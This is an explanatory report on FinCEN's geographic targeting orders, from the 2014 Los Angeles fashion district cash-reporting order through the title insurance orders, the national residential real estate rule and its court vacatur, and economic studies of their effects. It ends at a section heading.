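
One of the three indictments that prosecutors unsealed that day charged the textile firm Pacific Eurotex with failing to report cash, although agents had already told it of the duty. An undercover agent had made four cash deliveries to the firm, worth about $370,000 in all. They averaged about $92,500, roughly nine times the $10,000 threshold for filing Form 8300. The firm split its drug money into 384 bank deposits, mostly of $8,800, to avoid the banks' own reports. A firm willing to ignore the $10,000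 rule would probably ignore a $3,000 rule too.

The other case involved a $140,000 ransom a family paid to free a relative from the Sinaloa cartel. According to the indictment, QT Fashion, a maternity-wear wholesaler, took the cash and passed it through 17 other businesses in the district. An even split would be about $8,200 each, below $10,000 but well above $3,000. Keeping every payment under $3,000 would have required at least 47 of them. So the lower threshold could have mattered, but only if some of the 17 businesses had been honest enough to file reports.

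### What the order required

The U.S. Attorney's Office requested the order, which FinCEN signed on 26 September 2014. It took effect on 9 October and lasted 180 days. It covered an area of about a square mile bounded by East 8th, East 16th, Santee and South Central Avenue. One of the indicted businesses, an underwear importer, had its office just outside the fashion district, according to Apparel News, so the order presumably did not apply there.

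Within the area, a covered business had to file Form 8300 whenever it received more than $3,000 in cash. Related payments within 24 hours counted together, so a buyer who paid $2,000 in the morning and $2,000 in the afternoon for the same goods would trigger a report. At the wholesaler's prices, the old threshold equaled about 800 pairs of jeans and the new one about 240. A small retailer restocking with cash could easily buy 240 pairs.

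The order barred the shop from taking the money until the customer showed valid photo identification with an address. A passport alone was not enough, because it does not give the holder's permanent address. The customer also had to provide a phone number and state in writing whether they were buying for someone else. If so, the shop had to find out who supplied the money, where the customer collected it, who would receive the goods and where the goods were going.

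These questions fit the peso exchange closely. In the jeans example, the courier would have to name the source of the cash in Los Angeles and the recipient of the jeans in Mexico, and an investigator could ask what connected the two. The courier could lie, but the false statement would then be on file with details the shop could check, such as the courier's name and a copy of their photo identification.

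FinCEN does not appear to have renewed the order. Apparel News reported that it ended on 6 April 2015, the date in the order itself. According to an article on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, FinCEN extended it for another 180 days in February 2015, but this is probably a mistake. The Los Angeles order still had two months to run then, while a separate order for cash couriers at the California border was due to expire that month, and FinCEN renewed it.

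### Shopkeepers as reporters

Banks have forms, software and staff for reporting cash, but most of the Los Angeles shops would first have had to learn that the order existed. The government sent most copies by express mail, and federal agents delivered about 60 by hand. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that agents had visited those shops for a reason but would not say what it was.

The shop then had to tell all its employees about the order and was responsible for any mistakes they made. To file, it had to apply for an account in FinCEN's electronic system, obtain a digital certificate and register. The published order is in English and does not provide for translation or training. It lists a telephone line for questions, open from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time, or 5 a.m. to 3 p.m. in Los Angeles. In their announcements, FinCEN and the U.S. Attorney's Office told businesses to review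 the order and call that number, but did not mention help in another language. Local officials or trade groups may have provided some, but the shops were still responsible for understanding the order.

One denim wholesaler in the district was unconcerned and said people should follow the rules, while another expected the forms to inconvenience his customers when business was already slow. The head of the district's business association said the order had spread gloom more widely than the raids had, because it covered most of the district, including many honest firms. Jere Miles of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) replied that honest firms would benefit. Traffickers will accept a loss on goods to move their money, so a shop that refuses drug cash has to compete with shops that can sell for less.

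The harder problem for the government was finding shops that did not file. Shops that hide large payments and shops that receive none both file no reports. Regular examinations can expose the difference at banks, but an ordinary shop may never have one. FinCEN relied on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to examine these businesses. The agreement delegating that work is dated 10 April 2015, four days after the order ended, according to Mayer Brown's *US FinCEN's First Enforcement Action for Violation of a Geographic Targeting Order*. If there was no earlier agreement, the IRS could not have examined shops for FinCEN while the order was in force.

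FinCEN could also use the reports it already receives of large cash deposits to look for shops that bank a lot of cash but never file Form 8300. Section 5326 also lets the Treasury make banks ask a depositor for copies of its reports, but the Los Angeles order did not use that power. Both checks would miss cash that a shop spent or hid instead of depositing, and the first would also miss deposits split to stay below $10,000.

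### The perfume shop that filed nothing

The only detailed public account of how one shop responded comes from a penalty against A&S World Trading, which sold perfume in the district under the name Fine Fragrance, mostly to other businesses and mostly for cash. IRS examiners arrived in September 2015, five months after the order ended. They found that the company had made more than $4.6 million in sales involving cash since receiving its copy of the order. It should have reported 114 transactions, worth about $2.33 million in total, and had reported none.

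Those transactions averaged about $20,400, twice the ordinary $10,000 threshold. At least some of them, and probably many, would therefore have required a report without the order. The lower threshold may have increased the number of names on the list proportionally more than the dollar total.

The company then tried to file all 114 reports. It sent them on paper to the wrong agency, without any customer information, and the IRS rejected them. Late reporting is a poor substitute for reporting on time because a shop that did not ask for identification at the sale can rarely establish who the customer was a year later. The chief executive said he had not known about the order. FinCEN rejected this excuse because the company had received a copy, and it treated the violations as willful.

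FinCEN estimated 25 minutes a transaction, so 114 reports would have taken about 48 hours, or less than two hours a week over the 180 days. A perfume seller asking wholesale buyers for identification and delivery addresses for the first time would have needed longer, but the time was still small relative to the sums involved. Shopkeepers may have worried more about losing customers who did not want to answer.

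FinCEN imposed a $275,000 penalty on 31 March 2022, seven and a half years after it signed the order. The penalty equalled about $2,400 for each missing report, or 12 percent of the unreported cash. FinCEN described this as its first enforcement action for breach of a geographic targeting order, although prosecutors had won a guilty plea for the same failure in New York in 1997.

The government normally has six years from each transaction to impose such a penalty. For the last sales under the order, that period would have ended in April 2021. Mayer Brown explains that FinCEN could still act in 2022 because A&S had agreed to suspend the time limit. The penalty, the first for breaking one of these orders, can warn businesses under later orders, but it came too late to change anyone's behavior while the Los Angeles order was in force.

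### Did less drug money reach the district?

Thom Mrozek, a spokesman for the prosecutors, told Apparel News after the order expired that there had been a "substantial decline in large cash transactions" in the district. He attributed the decline to the order but gave no figures, and cited only "information and intelligence" as evidence. If he was relying on the number of reports, a fall could mean that shops were taking less cash or that they had stopped reporting it. Evidence from informants or surveillance would be more convincing.

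Even a real decline would be hard to credit to the order. Officers had raided the district and seized $90 million a month before the order began, and the raids alone would frighten off couriers. No similar district had the raids without the order, for comparison. Traffickers also had time to prepare, since the trade press reported after the raids that officials wanted an order, and FinCEN announced the order a week before it took effect.

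David Shirk, who studies Mexican drug violence at the University of San Diego, predicted that the cartels would quickly move to another industry or city. Miles said that an operation of this size stops the cartels' business, and "the question is for how long." The Los Angeles Times cited estimates that traffickers send $19 billion to $29 billion from the United States to Mexico each year. The cash seized was less than half a percent of that.

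Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the Los Angeles order. Officials have not said how many reports the shops filed, how many shops should have filed but did not, or how many investigations the reports helped. Without those numbers, nobody can compare the value of the information with its cost to businesses.

The prosecutions do not show what the order achieved. The best-documented cases began with informants and undercover work before the order existed. Two Pacific Eurotex executives received prison sentences of two years and 18 months in December 2018 for a scheme that ran from 2012 to the day of the raids. The clothing company Ambiance Apparel also agreed to plead guilty, and its schemes ended in September 2014, according to ICE. Cases from the district have continued since. The IRS's *L.A. fashion district wholesaler and executives sentenced for money laundering* (2025)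 describes a jeans importer that left more than $17 million from cash transactions off its tax returns. A report under the 2014 order might have helped in a case like that, but there is no public evidence that one did.

### Exporters, check cashers and couriers

The Miami order for electronics exporters began three weeks after the Los Angeles order ended and followed the same model. Exporters there were allegedly taking drug cash for goods shipped to South America. They had to collect similar information about the customer and the recipient, and also describe the goods. According to JD Supra, the Miami order counted cashier's checks and money orders as currency, which made it harder to avoid a report by changing the means of payment. With its renewal, the order lasted until April 2016. The Sinaloa cartel was a target in both cities, but investigators may have found a trade that already existed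 in Miami rather than one that the Los Angeles order had pushed there.

The order for South Florida check cashers dealt with a different crime, in which thieves filed false tax returns in other people's names and cashed the refund checks with fake identification. A check casher could not prevent the false return but could record who collected the money, so the order required a photograph and a thumbprint and did not accept surveillance video. Businesses kept these records instead of filing them, so investigators could use them after discovering a fraud without sorting through thousands of reports. But FinCEN could not tell whether a business was complying unless someone visited it or asked for a record.

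The orders for cash couriers at the Mexican border placed the reporting duty on professional carriers. After Mexico restricted dollar deposits, more cash came back to the United States in armored cars, and officials suspected that much of it was going unreported. These orders are easier to enforce than one covering a shopping district, because carriers have to pass customs officers who can ask for the report.

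The California courier order also produced the clearest published lead from any of these orders. Fox Rothschild's *FinCEN Reveals That Geographic Targeting Orders Are Generating Meaningful Intelligence* quotes FinCEN's account of an 18-month investigation that began largely with information from the order. The reports led investigators to an armored car company that was bringing dollars and pesos from Mexican exchange houses and depositing them in the accounts of shell companies (companies with no real business). Bank records showed $45 million in cash deposits over 15 months, which the owners eventually wired to Mexico. Both owners pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program.

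Fox Rothschild matched this account to a San Diego case against a married couple who had told banks they traded in precious metals. If the match is right, each received five years' probation, and they forfeited $400,000, less than 1 percent of the deposits. The case is good evidence that a targeted report can start an investigation. But FinCEN chose it as a success story, and it is impossible to tell how often the order worked without the total number of reports and investigations.

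## Naming the owner: cash purchases of homes since 2016

The earlier orders mostly dealt with businesses that handled banknotes. In January 2016 FinCEN used the same power on home sales, where the money usually moves by check or bank transfer. It ordered title insurers to report companies that bought expensive homes in Manhattan or Miami-Dade County without a loan, and to name the people who owned those companies. A purchase without a loan counts as an "all-cash purchase" however the buyer pays.

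### The buyer without a lender

Banks that lend to home buyers must run an anti-money-laundering program, with written controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent tests, and must report suspicious activity. In 2012 FinCEN extended both requirements to home lenders that are not banks. GAO cites a survey in which 88 percent of recent buyers had financed their purchase, so these requirements covered most sales.

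A buyer without a loan dealt only with the seller and the people who arranged the closing, such as attorneys and title insurers. None of them had to run an anti-money-laundering program or report suspicious transactions. They had to report cash payments of more than $10,000, but wire transfers did not count as cash. If the buyer was a company, the deed showed only the company's name, and most states did not ask who owned a company when it was formed.

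The money usually passed through a bank with its own anti-money-laundering duties. FinCEN was concerned that a bank processing a company's check would have trouble finding out who had bought the house and where the funds came from. A separate 2016 FinCEN rule reduced this problem by generally requiring banks to identify the owners of companies that open accounts. But a bank's file on a customer does not show investigators which house the customer bought.

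Congress had tried to close the gap much earlier. In 1988 it added people involved in real-estate closings to the Bank Secrecy Act's definition of a financial institution, and in 2001 it required them to have anti-money-laundering programs. FinCEN gave them a temporary exemption in 2002 so it could study the industry. It asked for comments in 2003 but went no further, and the exemption was still in place in 2020.

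Press reports in 2015 about anonymous companies buying luxury homes renewed FinCEN's interest. The agency reviewed criminal cases and counted 599 properties, together worth more than $147 million, that were subject to forfeiture for money laundering between 2012 and 2015. They averaged about $245,000 each, far below the prices at which the first orders applied. The forfeitures were good evidence that launderers bought homes but weak evidence that they mainly bought luxury ones, although police may have caught the owners of cheaper homes more easily than rich buyers with layers of companies.

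### Why FinCEN chose title insurers

Title insurance compensates a lender or buyer if the buyer turns out not to have clear ownership of the property. Title insurers are involved in nearly all US home sales, so FinCEN could reach most purchases in any state through one kind of business. The orders covered only 29 insurers by 2020, compared with about 2,300 businesses in the Los Angeles fashion district. The insurers sell most policies through agents, and each insurer was responsible for making its agents comply.

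FinCEN's orders at first covered only some title insurers. A buyer could avoid a report by using an insurer that wasn't covered, and this put the covered firms at a disadvantage with customers who valued privacy. For both reasons, FinCEN later extended the orders to every US title insurer.

FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Covering Title Insurance Company* (2025), the last of the public orders, gave insurers 30 days after closing to file a report. The insurer had to name the company, the person representing it and each beneficial owner, and keep copies of identity documents for the people it named. It also had to report the price, the address and the method of payment.

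A beneficial owner was anyone who directly or indirectly owned at least 25 percent of the company buying the home. Suppose a woman owns 40 percent of the buyer, and a second company, owned entirely by one man, owns the other 60 percent. He indirectly owns 60 percent of the buyer, so the report must name both people. But if five siblings own 20 percent each, the report names no owner. The test also depends on honest answers about who really owns the shares.

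To limit the burden on insurers, FinCEN reused forms designed for cash transactions. The currency transaction report has no box for a beneficial owner, so insurers had to enter the owner as someone on whose behalf the transaction was made, the same label they used for the company. Nearly 38 percent of the reports filed between March 2016 and June 2019 did not identify a beneficial owner in the proper field. FinCEN told GAO that the form was the main cause, and that some insurers had put the name in another field where analysts could still find it. The share of reports with no owner listed anywhere was therefore lower.

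### Ten years of changes

FinCEN repeatedly changed the area, the price and the means of payment. The table shows the main public versions.

| In force from | Area | Minimum price | Means of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Manhattan; Miami-Dade County | $3 million; $1 million | Currency, cashier's checks, certified checks, traveler's checks and money orders |
| August 2016 | More counties in New York, Florida, California and Texas | $500,000 to $3 million, depending on the area | Personal and business checks added |
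| September 2017 | Honolulu added | $500,000 to $3 million | Funds transfers added |
| November 2018 | 12 metropolitan areas in nine states | $300,000 | Virtual currency added |
| October 2025 | Parts of 13 states, and the District of Columbia | $300,000; $50,000 in Baltimore | No further change |

The first version left a large gap because it applied only when a buyer used one of the listed means of payment for any part of the price. It covered a company that bought a $4 million Manhattan apartment with a cashier's check, but not one that paid entirely by wire or with an ordinary business check. A wire is a normal way to pay for an expensive home, so the order could miss honest buyers by chance as well as launderers who paid by wire to avoid it.

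Within months, FinCEN extended the orders to cover personal and business checks. It added wires only after Congress extended the statute to bank transfers in August 2017. It later added virtual currency, which had been another way to pay without a report.

In 2018, FinCEN cut the threshold to $300,000 to find out whether launderers also bought ordinary homes, which it could not learn from reports about luxury ones. The cut was 90 percent in Manhattan and 70 percent in Miami-Dade, but $300,000 was still above the average value of the forfeited properties.

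FinCEN reportedly also issued a confidential order to title insurers in 2018. GAO's history covers only the public orders, so the record of changes may be incomplete. Secrecy could only briefly stop buyers from planning around a new threshold, because the insurer's agent still had to ask the buyer for its owners' identity documents.

The orders continued to expand, and in 2020 they covered 17 counties and the five boroughs of New York City. By October 2025 they covered the boroughs, 59 other counties and several independent cities. In Florida, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) listed only Miami-Dade, Broward and Palm Beach. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) also listed Gulf coast counties such as Collier and Lee, and the last order covered 11 Florida counties. The $50,000 threshold in Baltimore presumably reflected the city's many cheap houses.

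Not every change added reports. From November 2019 FinCEN excluded publicly traded US companies, since their owners are identifiable from other filings.

Throughout, buyers had ways to avoid being reported. A buyer could go without title insurance where state law allowed it, which was easiest for a unit in a new building with no previous owners. GAO notes that Treasury described this method of evasion in 2020. FinCEN accepted this gap because covering sales without a title insurer would have been more complex and expensive. A buyer could also use a trust, which did not count as a legal entity under the orders, or have a relative buy the home in their own name.

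### What the auditors found

The real-estate order was the first that FinCEN issued on its own initiative. Under earlier orders, the police or prosecutors who had asked for the reports knew what they wanted from them, and helped check the businesses and judge the results. Nobody had that role in the real-estate order, and FinCEN's written procedures covered only orders that a law enforcement agency had requested.

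GAO found that, without these procedures, FinCEN did not begin its first examination of a title insurer until July 2019, more than three years after the order took effect. It had chosen five insurers to examine but had no timetable for the others. In the meantime, it checked the reports it received for missing information, which could reveal incomplete forms but not sales that insurers had failed to report. FinCEN therefore had no reliable estimate of how many covered sales went unreported, the same problem as with the Los Angeles shops.

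Investigators were slow to use the reports because many didn't know about them. FinCEN had briefed some agencies at the start, but it began contacting them systematically only in mid-2018, after a new director told staff to do so. It held its first meeting for investigators about the orders in October 2019. Officials said an earlier meeting would have made little sense because their methods for analyzing the data did not produce results until that year. Although that explains why FinCEN didn't teach the methods sooner, it doesn't explain why it took so long to tell investigators that the data existed.

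FinCEN also had not finished an evaluation of the order. Staff began planning one in late 2018 and expected to publish it internally by mid-2019, but by March 2020 they could not say when it would be ready and had turned to a report on lessons learned instead. FinCEN had by then publicly renewed the order several times, and in May it did so for the eighth time. GAO recommended that future orders of this kind start with plans for oversight, outreach and evaluation, and FinCEN agreed.

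Agencies found uses for the reports. FBI officials said that nearly 7 percent of them named people or companies connected to the bureau's ongoing cases, more than half of which involved white-collar crime. Federal prosecutors said that a report linked a home to its real owner, a connection that would otherwise take much more work to establish. In court, they generally used the underlying documents, such as closing papers and copies of driver's licenses, instead of the report.

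Reports more often helped with existing investigations than started new ones. One group of task forces that investigates organized crime and drugs said it had used the data to generate six to ten leads since 2016. Neither the FBI nor the prosecutors GAO interviewed knew of a report that had led to the seizure of a property. Five agencies did not track which reports their investigations used, so no total was available. Some officials said it was too early to judge, because investigations can take years.

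The FBI and some prosecutors thought the orders had deterred launderers as well, although economists have reached conflicting estimates of their effect on purchases.

### What the 37 percent overlap measures

At each renewal, FinCEN checked how many of the reported purchases involved a person or company that was also the subject of a suspicious activity report. By 15 August 2019, title insurers had reported 23,659 purchases, and 8,652 of them (37 percent) involved such a person or company.

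The 37 percent figure does not establish how many buyers were suspected launderers or how many purchases involved dirty money. Banks can be penalized for failing to file a suspicious activity report but rarely face consequences for filing too many, and the suspicion may have nothing to do with the house. FinCEN officials told GAO that they were careful with the figure because a bank's suspicion is not a legal finding that a crime took place.

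The way FinCEN counted also raises the percentage. Each purchase involved a company, its representative and usually at least one owner, and a match for any of them was enough. Suppose a purchase involves three names, each with an independent 14 percent chance of appearing in a suspicious activity report. The chance that at least one of them appears is

1 − 0.86³ ≈ 0.36

so a 14 percent rate for each name would produce an overlap of about 36 percent. In practice the names are related, which makes the effect smaller, but the percentage for purchases would still be higher than for individual buyers.

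The most serious problem is the lack of a comparison. People who can pay $1 million for a home without a loan tend to have several bank accounts and make large transfers, so banks have more chances to file reports on them. To know whether buying through a company is a warning sign, FinCEN would need the overlap for similar buyers who bought in their own names, or for companies that took out a mortgage. If the overlap were also 37 percent in those groups, the figure would show only that banks often report wealthy people.

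The overlap can still help an investigator who is already interested in someone by connecting that person to a valuable asset, but it cannot measure how much crime there is in the housing market. Its later rise to 42 percent does not show that the problem got worse either, because FinCEN had meanwhile changed the areas and prices the orders covered, and banks had had more years to report the same people.

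### From renewals to a national rule

FinCEN needed reasonable grounds for each renewal, and it generally cited the reports' value to investigators. A database of thousands of company owners will nearly always be useful to someone, and the test does not require FinCEN to weigh that benefit against the cost or show that a smaller order would be inadequate. GAO warned that without an evaluation, FinCEN could not plan when to end the orders or decide whether to replace them with a permanent rule.

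FinCEN could correct the orders' terms each time it renewed them, whereas a national rule takes much longer to change. But investigators had reasons to want a national rule, since a buyer could avoid the orders by choosing a house in a county they didn't cover. Members of one task force told GAO that permanent reporting would give them time to assess its value. Another task force found the reports useful but opposed covering the whole country.

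FinCEN proposed a national rule in February 2024, received more than 620 comments, and adopted the rule that August with few changes. The rule had no minimum price, covered gifts as well as sales, applied to trusts as well as companies, and counted people with substantial control as beneficial owners (Granwell and Titens, 2026, *What Is Going on with FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?*). In the example of the five siblings, the one who ran the company would now have to be named in the report.

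The rule also covered purchases made without title insurance. It ranked seven functions in a closing, from acting as settlement agent to preparing the deed. Whoever performed the highest-ranked function in a sale had to report it, unless they agreed in writing that someone else on the list would. The reporting business could generally rely on the buyer's written certification of who the owners were. Purchases by individuals in their own names and purchases of commercial property remained exempt.

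By FinCEN's estimate, the rule would have produced between 800,000 and 850,000 reports a year, roughly 120 times the average of about 6,800 that insurers filed under the local orders up to August 2019. The form had 111 fields. FinCEN put the first year's cost at between $428 million and $690 million, or about $680 a report at the midpoint. A compliance firm later argued that the burden was far smaller, according to MLex's *US real estate rule far less burdensome than anticipated, compliance firm says*. Compliance firms have a commercial interest in such rules, and businesses had very little time to find out what this one cost.

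FinCEN had planned to require reports from 1 December 2025 but postponed the rule, which took effect on 1 March 2026. A federal court in Texas struck it down 18 days later. Reports on sales that closed on 1 March were not due until 30 April, so the rule ended before any business had to file one.

### Flowers Title v. Bessent

Flowers Title Companies sued the Treasury in April 2025, arguing that Congress had never authorized such a rule. Section 5326, the basis for the local orders, lets FinCEN demand reports of any transaction without showing that it is suspicious, but only within a geographic area and for a limited time. FinCEN based the permanent national rule on two other provisions of the Bank Secrecy Act.

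Section 5318(g)(1) allows the Treasury to require reports of "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". Both sides accepted that a transaction is suspicious if it tends to make people suspect something is wrong, even on slight evidence. FinCEN argued that a whole class of transactions can meet this test. It said that purchases by companies and trusts without a regulated lender avoid the usual checks, and that criminals had used them in many cases. It also cited the 42 percent overlap between 2017 and early 2024.

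Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas rejected the argument in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He agreed that FinCEN did not have to examine every sale and that the rule could cover legitimate ones. But he reasoned that criminals use almost every kind of transaction, so if a few bad examples were enough, FinCEN could demand reports of nearly anything. FinCEN did not dispute that buyers also have ordinary reasons to avoid a loan, such as saving interest, or that investors often use companies to limit their legal risk.

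The judge gave the overlap little weight because it came only from places and prices FinCEN had chosen, and because banks may report too much out of caution. These are sound objections to treating the overlap as proof about the whole country. But he did not explain how much evidence would make a class of transactions suspicious, and the agreed definition is easy to meet.

The other provision, section 5318(a)(2), lets the Treasury require businesses to "maintain appropriate procedures, including the collection and reporting of certain information". FinCEN read this as a separate power to require reports. Kernodle thought it covered only procedures for making reports that some other provision required. He reasoned that "reporting" in the statute is a kind of procedure, just as the chocolate is ice cream if a shop serves ice cream, including chocolate and strawberry. On FinCEN's reading, he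 added, Congress would have had no need for the narrower power over suspicious transactions, and FinCEN could use the broader power to avoid the narrower one's limit.

The statute's text gives the government a reasonable reply. Congress said these procedures were for ensuring compliance with the Act and for guarding against money laundering. The second purpose would add little if businesses needed procedures only for duties imposed elsewhere.

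A federal court in Florida had reached the opposite result a month earlier, in a case brought by the title insurer Fidelity National Financial. A magistrate judge concluded that the Act authorized the rule, that FinCEN had not acted arbitrarily, and that the rule did not violate the First or Fourth Amendment. The district judge adopted those conclusions on 19 February 2026. Six days later another Texas court, in *Corley v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, also upheld the rule, but that case was about whether Congress has constitutional power over local home sales, so it did not directly conflict with Kernodle's reading of the statute.

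Kernodle vacated the rule for everyone, not just for Flowers Title, so the government's victories elsewhere did not keep it in force. The government filed notice of its appeal to the Fifth Circuit on 11 May, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* (2026). Fidelity had appealed to the Eleventh Circuit on 17 April (*Notice of Appeal*, 2026). The American Land Title Association (2026), which had helped FinCEN train insurers for the local orders, filed a brief supporting Fidelity. So did a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber's case page, *Fidelity National Financial Inc. v. Bessent* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. A fourth case, in Puerto Rico, is on hold until the Fifth Circuit decides. Neither appeals court appears to have ruled yet.

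### Did the local orders survive?

Lawyers disagree about whether the local orders still applied after the Texas ruling. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Real Estate Reporting Rule Reversal* describes a return to these older orders. The law firm Foley calls them the main tool for reporting these sales, but also expects FinCEN to "resume issuing" them, which implies it had stopped.

When it renewed the orders in October 2025, FinCEN (2025) announced that they would expire on 28 February 2026 because the national rule would begin the next day. The order itself has the same end date. Striking down the rule could not revive an expired order, since FinCEN would have to make a new finding and issue a new order. It does not appear to have announced one, although it may have issued one confidentially.

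Kernodle wrote that vacating the rule would simply restore the earlier situation, but less reporting was required after his ruling than before the rule, when insurers in 13 states and the District of Columbia had to name the owners of companies that bought homes without a loan. He dated the rule from December 2025 and did not mention the postponement or the end of the local orders.

FinCEN confirmed in its *Residential Real Estate Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that businesses will not have to go back and report transfers that would have been reportable while the court's order was in force. A company that buys a home without a loan during the appeal can therefore keep its owner's name out of these reports permanently, even if the government wins.

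## Telling deterrence from displacement: two studies of the real-estate orders

Officials judged the New York and Los Angeles orders without knowing how much dirty money there had been before or where it went afterwards. Home purchases are easier to trace because counties record nearly every sale, usually with the buyer's name and often with the price and any mortgage, whether or not an order applies. Economists can therefore count both the purchases FinCEN was targeting and those a buyer might make instead.

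If the real-estate orders deterred launderers, all-cash purchases by companies should have fallen in the covered counties, with no matching rise in anything else. If the orders displaced launderers, substitutes should have risen, such as purchases by trusts or of homes priced just under the threshold. Two teams looked for these patterns in data from the property website Zillow. One found that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about two-thirds, while the other found no clear change.

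### Comparing counties with and without an order

A simple count before and after an order can't separate its effect from everything else happening in the housing market. A method called difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in places that had no order. Suppose companies make the following numbers of cash purchases a month:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| County with an order | 200 | 150 |
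| County without an order | 100 | 90 |

Purchases fell by 10 percent in the county without an order. At the same rate, purchases in the county with the order would have fallen from 200 a month to 180. They fell to 150 instead, so the estimated effect of the order is 30 fewer purchases a month, or 17 percent. This estimate assumes that purchases in both counties would have changed at the same rate without the order, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

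Displacement between the counties would inflate this estimate. Suppose the market really fell by 20 percent, which would have left 160 purchases in the county with the order and 80 in the other, and ten buyers then moved from the first county to the second. The counts would again be 150 and 90, and the method would still report 30 lost purchases, although the order had deterred nobody. The method would also miss deterrence that spread nationwide. If news of the order drove away a quarter of the buyers in both counties, purchases would fall by the same proportion in each and the estimate would be zero.

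The real-estate orders suit this method because FinCEN introduced them in stages. It announced the orders for Manhattan and Miami-Dade in January 2016, then added more counties in July 2016 and November 2018. Until November 2018, a large city added that month is a better comparison for Miami than a rural county. An unrelated event is also less likely to explain the result, since it would have to affect different counties at each of the three dates.

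### A fall of two-thirds

Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, studied Zillow records from 17 states and the District of Columbia, where they could tell cash purchases from those with a mortgage. For their main result they used a regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump in a trend at a known date. Their equation was

*V* = α + β*D* + γ*R* + δ*DR* + ε

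Here *V* is the seasonally adjusted weekly dollar value of corporate cash purchases in a local market. *R* is the number of weeks since the first order took effect on 1 March 2016, and *D* is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The trend's slope is γ before the order and γ + δ after it. The economists wanted to measure the jump, β, and ε is random variation.

Using a year of data on each side, they estimated a drop of $652,273 a week in the average local market, with a standard error of $197,394. That gives a 95 percent interval of roughly $265,000 to $1.04 million. When they used a statistical routine to choose the period instead, the estimated drop was $402,103, and the interval just included zero.

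In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, the two economists reported a 66 percent fall in corporate cash purchases, worth $45 billion a year or about 7 percent of all home purchases in the sample. Their working paper put the fall at about 70 percent. They estimated that prices in the most expensive third of the market in targeted counties grew 4 to 5 percent less than expected over the following year. They concluded that many buyers had been using companies to hide from the US authorities, since buyers who used them only to limit legal risk or keep their names from the neighbors had no reason to leave.

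The $45 billion fall was much larger than the first order could have caused directly, since that order covered only expensive homes in two counties. According to the later study's figures, companies spent an average of about $37 billion a year on cash purchases at all prices in the covered counties it examined, so at least some of the fall must have happened elsewhere.

Hundtofte and Rantala found that purchases also fell sharply in counties without an order. They suspected that buyers feared further regulation, and pointed to FinCEN's public focus on shell companies. This is possible, but only if buyers in places with no order reacted strongly to an order that buyers in Miami could avoid by paying by wire. The economists also found little further effect when FinCEN extended the orders in August 2016, which is odd if fear of such an extension caused the original fall.

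Ozdagli, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, raised other doubts in *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets*. He asked why purchases had fallen so far when only about 30 percent of reported transactions involved someone a bank had already reported as suspicious. Corporate cash purchases had dropped from about 10 percent of the market to 2 percent, yet the estimated effect on prices was only 3.7 percent. He thought this fitted buyers switching to mortgages better than buyers leaving the market. He also asked why nobody seemed to have rushed to buy between the order's announcement in January and its start in March.

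The economists looked for displacement and found no clear evidence that buyers switched to trusts, avoided title insurance, bought several cheaper homes or moved to a neighboring county. But individuals made somewhat more cash purchases after the orders. According to ProMarket, people who would have used a company may have bought as individuals instead, changing only the legal form of the purchase, or other buyers may have taken their place. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show whether an individual buyer had planned to use a company.

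The study drew political attention before a journal published it. Senator Marco Rubio wanted to extend the orders nationwide after its release, according to Brookings' *The impact of Treasury’s pilot program on stemming the tide*.

### The same data, but no fall

Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, used Zillow data for 2014 to 2019, three years beyond the first order. They kept only counties with reasonably complete records and at least 2,500 sales with recorded prices a year, which left about 22 million purchases. In their main comparison, they used 18 counties with an order and more than 200 without one, leaving out the Texas counties, where sale prices are not public, and Honolulu.

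The usual form of difference-in-differences can give wrong results when orders start at different times, because it may compare a county that has just received an order with one that already had one. If the effect of the earlier order is still growing, the method subtracts part of that effect from the result. Collin and colleagues avoided this with an estimator developed by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, which compares each group of counties only with counties that do not yet have an order, then averages the results across groups. They also adjusted for differences in local GDP and house prices, and measured effects over the 12 months after each announcement.

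As a check, they ran the same test on people who bought in their own names with a mortgage. The orders didn't apply to these buyers, so an apparent effect on them would suggest that something else was moving the market. Economists call this a placebo outcome. The table gives the main estimates, with the paper's log-like units converted to percentages.

| Outcome in covered counties | Estimated change | 95% interval |
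|---|---|---|
| Corporate cash purchases, number | −4% | −18% to +12% |
| Corporate cash purchases, value | +1% | −16% to +20% |
| Corporate cash purchases as a share of all sales | −0.1 points | −0.8 to +0.6 points |
| Corporate cash purchases as a share of total value | +0.2 points | −0.8 to +1.1 points |
| Corporate cash purchases in the price ranges an order covered | +3% | −8% to +15% |
| Individual purchases with a mortgage, number (placebo) | −6% | −23% to +16% |
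| Individual purchases with a mortgage, value (placebo) | +2% | −15% to +21% |

None of these estimates differs clearly from zero. The number of corporate cash purchases fell slightly, but so did the number of mortgage purchases. The result did not depend much on the choice of method. Collin and colleagues ran 144 versions of the main test, changing, for example, the minimum number of sales and the price range. Only four gave a statistically significant result, fewer than the seven that chance alone would produce on average if the tests were independent. All four included very small counties.

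Companies buy homes for many legitimate reasons, and those purchases could mask a change in what launderers do. So the team also looked at companies that seemed more likely to be hiding an owner. Purchases by companies less than six months old fell by an estimated 7 percent, and purchases by companies registered in Delaware, Nevada or Wyoming rose by an estimated 2 percent, but both estimates had wide confidence intervals that included zero. Purchases by companies set up by mass formation agents rose by about 46 percent, the opposite of what deterrence would produce. That increase is statistically significant, but the team tested so many outcomes that a few were likely to be significant by chance.

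Banks did not file noticeably fewer suspicious activity reports in the covered counties, and house prices barely moved. For homes at every price level, the estimated effect was a fall of 0.2 or 0.3 percent, with intervals from about −1.4 to +0.8 percent. This contradicts the 4 to 5 percent effect Hundtofte and Rantala found.

### Blank codes and missing companies

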